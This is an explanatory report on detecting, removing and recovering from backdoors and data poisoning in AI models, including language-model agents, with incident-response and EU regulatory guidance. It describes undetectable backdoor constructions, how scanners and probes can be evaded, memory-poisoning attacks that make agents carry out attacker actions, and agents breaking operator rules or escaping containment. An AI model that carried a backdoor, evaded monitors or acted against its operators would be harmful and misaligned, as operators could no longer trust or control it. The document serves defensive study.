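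One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company builds a signature check into the model so that a valid signature in the input changes the decision. A tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model, but can't look inside them, can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help the tester create new ones. The researchers also show how to make such a backdoor survive further training.

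The other construction works even if the bank can inspect the weights and all the training data. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model built on random features, not the deep networks behind current language models.

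Both constructions need a malicious trainer. Someone who plants comments on web pages controls neither the random numbers nor the finished weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The bank trained its own replacement, so it has little extra reason for concern, but a company that downloads a replacement from an unknown supplier has to take the theory more seriously.

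Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only poison data cannot teach a model a rule for recognising triggers that is too complex for a defender to learn. The defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on as many labelled examples as the model learned it from.

In one experiment, the triggers were lists of 16 numbers with a high number in one secret position. Models trained on 10,000 triggered lists recognised new ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger rule instead depended on all 16 numbers and a secret set of multipliers, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

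The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which responders often lack. It also excludes attackers who craft the poisoned inputs around a secret key. If the team knows what the attacker wanted the model to output, it can search for inputs that produce it. Kaneko did this with an existing search method for triggers made of several strings that all had to be present. The method found good enough examples for triggers of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

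### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts, keeping only the last digit of each result, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 3 + 4 picks a random number, say 6, and asks the program for 3 + 6, which gives 9, and 4 − 6, which gives 8 because the digits wrap around. The user then asks for 9 + 8 and gets 7, the right answer, without asking for 3 + 4 directly. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

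Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods work on machine-learning models when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need to see the weights or trust the model's developer, but does need to know a rule that relates the correct answers to one another, as the rules of addition do for sums. Nobody knows such a rule for fraudulent payments or for helpful replies to a customer, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence.

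### What current scanners find

The bank's investigators can therefore only look for signs of a backdoor, and how well that works depends on the type of model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* compares two approaches. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, needs more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. The report describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

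Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that finds simple backdoors in language models fairly reliably. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that poisoned models often memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner needs the weights but no clean model, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
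2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Add each candidate string to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but by the 3/n rule its true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

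The scanner's detection rate was 83% on twelve poisoned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The researchers measured 77% for an earlier method called BAIT and 42% for another, ICLScan, even though they told ICLScan exactly what the attacker wanted the model to write.

A clean scan can be useful evidence. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a fixed-sentence backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of such backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it detects only half of the type the attacker used, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 18%.

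The detection rate may be much lower for other kinds of attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner has more trouble with varied outputs and may miss hidden ownership marks. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that it focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. They tested backdoors added by fine-tuning, so it is also unclear whether a model would reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from its pretraining.

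A team with a clean older model can compare it with the replacement in more detail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The researchers then run both models on many other prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most.

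One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary-prompt average on prompts with the trigger, and 3.7 above it on near misses. Prompts on related topics can therefore lead a team towards an unknown trigger. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts in their test set, and a responder's set may have none. They also found only weak evidence that this model had memorised its poison, and the Microsoft scanner depends on that memorisation.

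*BackFlush* proposes a quicker test, based on the observation that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily. It claims to need no clean reference model, but its detection formula compares the suspect model with one. For language models that only sort text into fixed categories, *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a trigger search that needs neither clean models nor the training data.

Triggers based on meaning remain difficult to identify. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoors did, identified such triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

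A scanner may also flag a model that nobody attacked. The TrojAI researchers found that models can learn similar weaknesses from ordinary data, for example by associating cows with grass. The team may still want to fix such a weakness, since an attacker could exploit it, but finding one doesn't prove that the poison survived retraining.

### A staged return

The bank can't rule out a hidden backdoor in the new model, but by putting the model into service gradually, it can limit the damage a backdoor would do.

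Testing a replacement model starts with replaying the known attack. Suppose the logs contain 300 stolen-card payments to the criminals' shops. If the new model approves 12% of them, and also 12% of similar stolen-card payments to other shops, it isn't favoring the criminals' shops. If it approves 40% of the payments to the criminals' shops and still only 12% of the others, the backdoor has probably survived. A team testing a language model should also try fragments of the trigger, because in the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The team should keep some triggered examples out of any repair, so that it can test the repaired model on them.

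The bank then runs the old and new models on the same million past payments. Retraining alone changes some answers, so the bank trains a second clean model to measure the normal rate of disagreement. Suppose the two clean models disagree on 4,000 payments, and the old and new models on 5,000. The bank should check whether the 5,000 disagreements cluster around particular shops. If the old model approves payments to a small shop and the new one declines them, the investigators may have found another of the criminals' shops. This comparison won't reveal a shop whose false labels are still in the training data, because both models will have learned to approve its payments.

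Next, the new model scores live payments while the reviewers and the fallback rules still make the decisions. This can reveal faults that old data doesn't, such as a live payment record with a missing field. It can't yet show how much fraud the model misses, because customers may take weeks to dispute a payment. At this stage, an agent needs either a simulated environment or software that records its proposed actions without carrying them out.

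The bank can then let the model decide a random 1% of payments. If the criminals could still steal $200,000 a day with the model deciding every payment, they could steal about $2,000 a day with it deciding 1%. If they make 100 attempts, the chance that at least one reaches the new model is 63%. The bank has a fair chance of seeing an attack while the losses are small, provided reviewers keep checking the model's approvals.

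For agents, permissions matter as much as the share of traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends restoring network and messaging access in steps, after the team has replaced passwords and keys, checked the rules that limit the agent's tools, and run canary tests. A canary might be a fake password or a worthless file that raises an alarm if the agent sends or deletes it. Software outside the model should enforce the limits, because a backdoored model can ignore its instructions.

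Before the release begins, the bank should write down the conditions for withdrawing the model. It could withdraw the model if approvals at any one shop rise far above the rate for similar shops, or if reviewers find three connected stolen-card payments that the model approved. Many release systems automatically return to the previous version when something goes wrong. Here that version is the poisoned September model, so the bank must set the system to return to the rules and reviewers instead.

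Monitoring should continue after the full release, since a trigger may not appear for months. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can sometimes detect when a backdoor is about to activate. The same analysis of agent systems cites a test in which probes scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who knows about a probe might be able to train the backdoor to avoid it.

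### Rules that require fresh validation

Some organisations also have to satisfy a regulator. In the US, medical devices similar to ones already on the market can be cleared through the 510(k) process, and their makers need a new clearance for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2017, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that a software change generally doesn't need a new clearance if its only effect is to strengthen cybersecurity or return the device to its cleared specification. A retrained model may not qualify for this exception, because retraining can change answers unrelated to the poison.

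Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. A change that follows the plan needs no new clearance. A manufacturer that wants to respond quickly to poisoning could include retraining on cleaned data in such a plan, together with the tests the new model must pass.

The 2011 US guidance on model risk for banks, SR 11-7, called for people with no stake in the result to validate a model before its first use and after material changes. Regulators can revise such guidance, so a bank should check which version applies. The 2011 text also recommended comparing the old and new models' predictions with actual outcomes. After a poisoning, the bank should use only corrected labels for this comparison, because the false ones would favour the old model.

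### What the old model leaves behind

Switching to the new model doesn't change the versions that staff fine-tuned from the old one, or the compressed copies of it on phones and laptops. The team should list these versions, replay the known attack on each, and rebuild them from the clean replacement. Even a version that passes the replay should be replaced, because it may respond to a trigger the team hasn't found.

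Models trained on the old model's outputs are harder to find. If those outputs contained the harmful behaviour, any model trained on them could learn it. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which attackers poisoned what a teacher model observed, and a student model trained on the teacher's records learned to leak data. If the outputs look harmless, the team should first check models that started from the same weights as the old one, since hidden traits seem to pass only between such models.

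An agent can also store an attacker's instructions outside its weights. The analysis of agent systems cites experiments in which documents and web pages caused assistants to save false memories, with a success rate of up to 99.8% for one model. When the assistants later retrieved these memories, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. A replacement model that reads the same memories may also take that action.

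The paper's list of parts to rebuild therefore goes well beyond the weights:

| Part of the agent | What may remain | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, summaries and records of past tasks | Instructions saved from an attacker's text | Recreate them from records with a known source |
| Retrieval index, which the agent searches for documents | Poisoned documents | Rebuild it from checked documents |
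| Startup files and settings | Instructions the agent reads every time it starts | Restore them from a separately protected copy |
| Skills, plugins and chat templates | Altered code or instructions | Reinstall approved versions |
| Hooks and editor tasks, which run automatically | Commands that reinstall the attacker's software | List them all and delete any that nobody can explain |
| Other agents that share data with this one | Copies of the old memories or settings | Keep synchronisation off until every agent is clean |

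In May 2026, malicious software packages known as Mini Shai-Hulud added commands to the settings of coding agents and text editors. The commands ran automatically when a developer started a session or opened a folder. They stole passwords and keys and looked for other projects to infect. Replacing the agent's model would not have removed the commands.

Developers who have published a model's weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded. They can take down the files, publish their hashes so users can recognise them, and offer a clean replacement. Publishing the trigger would let users filter it and test their own versions, but it would also let anyone attack the copies still in use. A developer could first give the trigger to the largest known users and to companies that host the model, then publish it once they have had time to switch.

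## What response guides and reporting rules say, and what to prepare

Published guides give a team that discovers a poisoned model sound general steps but little help in carrying them out. In some cases, the law also limits what the team may change before it has told the authorities.

### Advice on poisoned models

CoSAI gives the most direct advice, in a framework that keeps NIST's phases. For eradication, it recommends removing the poisoned data and rolling the model back to a secure version. For recovery, it recommends retraining from a trusted baseline if the incident involved training data, then checking the new model's performance, robustness and fairness before a full release.

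The bank couldn't have followed this advice as written, because it had no secure version left. CoSAI's response steps don't cover how to recognise a secure version or what to do if every stored version is poisoned.

CoSAI also classes data poisoning as a data incident and a backdoor as a model incident, and recommends remedies for the level the attacker compromised. But the same attack is often both, and a team that treated the bank's case only as a data incident might clean the archive and leave the September model in service.

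The gap is clearest in CoSAI's sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures, each for one type of incident, in a format that software can process. In the playbook for poisoned training data, a program scans the dataset for odd labels or shifts in the data. A person then compares the results with known poisoning patterns and judges how likely an attack is. The playbook ends there and gives no steps for responding to a confirmed attack.

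In prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions into text that a model reads. Under the playbook for this attack, the team suspends the user's session, filters the retrieved document or takes the agent offline, depending on where the instructions came from. Under the playbook for poisoned agent memory, the team isolates the session, examines the stored entries, and deletes or corrects them. If the attack changed how the agent plans, the team also resets or retrains it.

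CoSAI recommends that every playbook cover containment, eradication, recovery and communication. The poisoning playbook omits these parts, but CoSAI labels it as a playbook for detection, so the omission is deliberate. An organisation that adopts it has to write the missing parts itself, starting with an order to suspend retraining and every job that deletes old models.

CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents defines an incident to cover both the AI system and any other system that it enables or creates. Raunak and Cihon adopted this definition for NIST's workshop in May 2026. On a natural reading, a product that depends on a poisoned model is part of the incident even if no attacker touched the product.

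### Where US agencies draw the line

The US government's AI Action Plan directed NIST to include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced two projects, one to update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI, including data poisoning, and another to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. They also listed existing resources, including guides from In-Q-Tel and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

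At the same workshop, Nelson asked which example incidents justify new guidance. That is hard to answer for poisoning because few real cases are public, so NIST may have to base much of its advice on laboratory experiments.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on a related problem, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

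The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agencies count the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. For example, if an agent deletes a company's files because of a planted trigger, the company has a cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident.

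This distinction depends on the cause, which a responder may not know for weeks. The early steps of stopping the agent, saving the evidence and working out what it did are much the same in both cases. The cases differ more at recovery. The agencies' only practice for that stage is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. That may be enough for an agent that got out through a badly configured network, but a backdoored agent would still have its backdoor. The team should therefore look for signs of poisoning before it treats the case as a control incident.

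### Old phases or new playbooks

Microsoft argues that most fundamentals of incident response, such as containing the harm first, still hold for AI. But it acknowledges that a model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow, so passing one test doesn't prove that a fix worked, and investigators may never isolate a single defect. It therefore recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage of a repair.

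Other specialists put more weight on procedures written for AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but didn't put them in the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although playbooks aren't among the examples they give of recommendations that could help their business.

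These positions are compatible, since Microsoft also tells teams to extend their playbooks, and CoSAI combines NIST's phases with AI-specific procedures. Teams have good reason to keep the familiar phases, because a completely separate procedure for poisoned models would force them to identify the cause before they could act.

But responders need more detail than the phases alone provide. Microsoft's plan sets no deadline for fixing the source of the problem, which would take 161 days for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate. The emergency measures then have to last for months, and someone has to pay for them, maintain them and notice when attackers get around them. Responders are used to restoring a clean backup, so they also need specific instructions for when none exists.

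Research on AI agents offers little to put in those instructions. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and sorted the 452 safeguards they found by purpose:

| Purpose | Examples | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Checking where files came from, restricting tools | 247 |
| Detection | Scanners, monitoring of the agent's actions | 141 |
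| Containment | Isolated environments, narrow permissions | 48 |
| Correction | Cleaning memory, removing poisoned documents, replacing the agent | 14 |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying others, response procedures | 2 |

Many of these safeguards are also untested. The researchers found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, and in 382 of them nobody had measured whether it worked. They rated only 32 of the 278 tested cases as strong protection. In one test, further fine-tuning on clean data gave only limited protection against a backdoor planted in an agent's weights.

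The counts describe published research, not what companies do. They also leave out much of the work on repairing image classifiers, because the review covered only attacks that affect an agent's behaviour or actions. The two people who sorted the safeguards agreed on the type only 69% of the time before settling their differences. But correction and recovery together make up just 3.5% of the total, so moving a dozen safeguards between rows would hardly change the overall pattern.

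### Reporting before changing the model

In the EU, a team may have to inform the authorities before it alters a model. This rule is in Article 73 of the AI Act and applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The Act calls an organisation that develops a system, or markets it under its own name, the provider, and one that uses the system the deployer. The bank built and uses its own model, so it would be both, but it would have to check whether its fraud model counts as high-risk.

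Providers must report serious incidents, meaning those that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A backdoor that a team finds before it has harmed anyone would therefore probably not need a report under this article.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. The table gives the deadlines from the European Commission's *Article 73*, a page with the current legal text, and its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The table also includes NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors such as energy and transport.

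| Duty | Time limit after learning of the incident |
|---|---|
| Provider reports a serious incident | 15 days |
| Provider reports a death | 10 days |
| Provider reports serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Deployer informs the provider (draft guidance) | 24 hours |
| Organisation covered by NIS2 reports a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |

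Providers have at most 15 days to report, while the three models in the earlier estimates take 28, 41 and 161 days to replace. A provider will therefore have to report long before it has a new model, and perhaps before it has traced the poison. The Act allows an incomplete first report for this reason.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first, but the article does not require it to wait for their approval.

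The European Commission interprets "altering" broadly in its draft guidance. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, changes to log files, and overwriting training datasets. If the bank's model were covered, the bank would have to give notice before deleting the 910 false labels from its only archive. It would do better to keep the archive unchanged and build the clean dataset from a copy.

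Even an emergency filter might count as a configuration change. A provider can contain an incident quickly and still comply if it prepares a short notice and a list of contacts in advance, so that informing the authorities takes ten minutes. It can also send new requests to the fallback, which leaves the suspect model unchanged.

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, didn't postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

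A system already in use by then falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining on cleaned data counts as a significant change, and the Commission's interpretation could change. The final guidance was still unpublished according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which was written after the amendment appeared in July 2026.

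Banks in the EU must already report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The Commission's draft treats DORA as equivalent for certain financial systems, so those systems would need a report under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. For example, if poisoned data made a credit model reject applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the bank might have to report that under Article 73.

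Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In the United States, federal rules vary by industry, and every state has its own law on data breaches. CoSAI advises organisations to consult a lawyer about which rules apply.

### When the supplier and the user are different companies

CoSAI makes suppliers responsible for the robustness of a model, its safety training and the infrastructure it runs on. Customers are responsible for their prompts, their own filters and detecting incidents. The customer is therefore the most likely to notice that a model has been poisoned, but usually can't fix it.

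Under the Commission's draft, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's duties. A recruitment agency using someone else's screening model could then send the report, stop using the model and save its own records, but it could hardly investigate weights and training data that it doesn't have.

Many products involve a third company. If a software firm builds the screening tool on a large developer's language model, the firm is the tool's provider and the developer is the firm's supplier. The amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to meet its obligations. Companies that break this rule can be fined. The rule exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models.

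The European Union also requires the original provider to help a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, including by disclosing known limitations and allowing access for testing. The provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A company planning to adapt someone else's system should therefore read the provider's terms before it starts.

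### What to prepare

The most useful preparations have to be in place before the poisoning happens. For example, nobody can reliably reconstruct provenance records afterwards, and without them investigators have to search the whole archive for poisoned data.

The records need little storage space. At 200 bytes per item, a record of the bank's ten million payments takes 2 gigabytes, and one of 260 million documents takes 52. Most of the work is in engineering, since every program that copies, filters or rewrites data has to preserve the link to the source. CoSAI also recommends tracking which users' inputs go into training, which would help a team trace poisoned feedback.

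Old checkpoints protect a company from ending up like the bank, with no clean version. Companies should keep them for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, but nobody knows how long that typically is. A reasonable policy is to keep one version from each of the last twelve months and one from each quarter of the two years before that, 20 in all. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 20 checkpoints take up 520 gigabytes, which would cost about $10 a month to store at a monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. For a 400-billion-parameter model, storage would cost about $320 a month.

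The training data costs more to keep, because retraining needs an exact copy of what the model learned from. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes and cost about $1,200 a month to store. That is little compared with a $74 million training run, but privacy law may prevent a company from keeping personal data for so long. The company should also check now and then that it can still load and run the oldest versions of its model.

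A company with a tested fallback doesn't have to choose between a poisoned model and no service. The bank's fallback rules cost it $70,000 a day when they replace the model completely, so testing them on a random 1% of payments for a week would cost about $4,900, and testing them on all payments for an hour would cost about $2,900. The full-load test matters because a system that copes with 1% of payments may fail when it has to process all of them.

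Manual review needs practice too. Two days of exercises a year for 40 reserve reviewers would cost the bank $50,000. In the earlier example, having reviewers ready saved the bank $31,000 a day, so two days of savings would cover a year of exercises.

Rehearsing a retraining run can reveal missing data, lost settings or software that no longer works while there is still time to fix them. The rehearsal can also test the investigators. The bank could copy its archive, add 500 false labels for an invented shop, train a model on the copy, and give the investigators one payment that the model wrongly approved. Because the organisers know where all 500 labels are, they can measure what share the investigators find. They must keep the copy away from the bank's real training data.

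The rehearsal would take the bank six hours of computing and perhaps two weeks of staff time. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a full run costs about $41,500, which a company might accept once a year. A full rehearsal is not feasible for the 400-billion-parameter model. Its developer could instead rebuild the dataset and train for an hour on 16,000 GPUs, for about $47,000, to check that the process still works. The developer could also practise tracing on a small model for less than $100 in computing.

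CoSAI recommends meeting every quarter to discuss an invented attack. The meeting takes only a few hours and can show that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the model off. It won't reveal that a backup is unreadable, so it can't replace the rehearsal.

Supplier contracts matter most to companies that have neither the weights nor the training data. Without an agreement, a supplier might delete its logs, withdraw the older version or take weeks to reply. A useful contract would require the supplier to:

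- warn customers when it finds poisoned data or a backdoor;
- disclose which of its models share a base model or training data;
- preserve logs and old versions on request;
- give enough notice before withdrawing a version for the customer to test another;
- name a contact who answers within 24 hours.

These terms take legal work and may raise the price. A small customer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It should then spend the money on testing a second supplier's model instead. Even under a negotiated contract, a supplier can't warn customers about a backdoor it hasn't found.

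A company that downloads an open-weight model from a stranger has no contract to enforce. It can still keep the original file with its hash and download date, and test a substitute built on a different base model.
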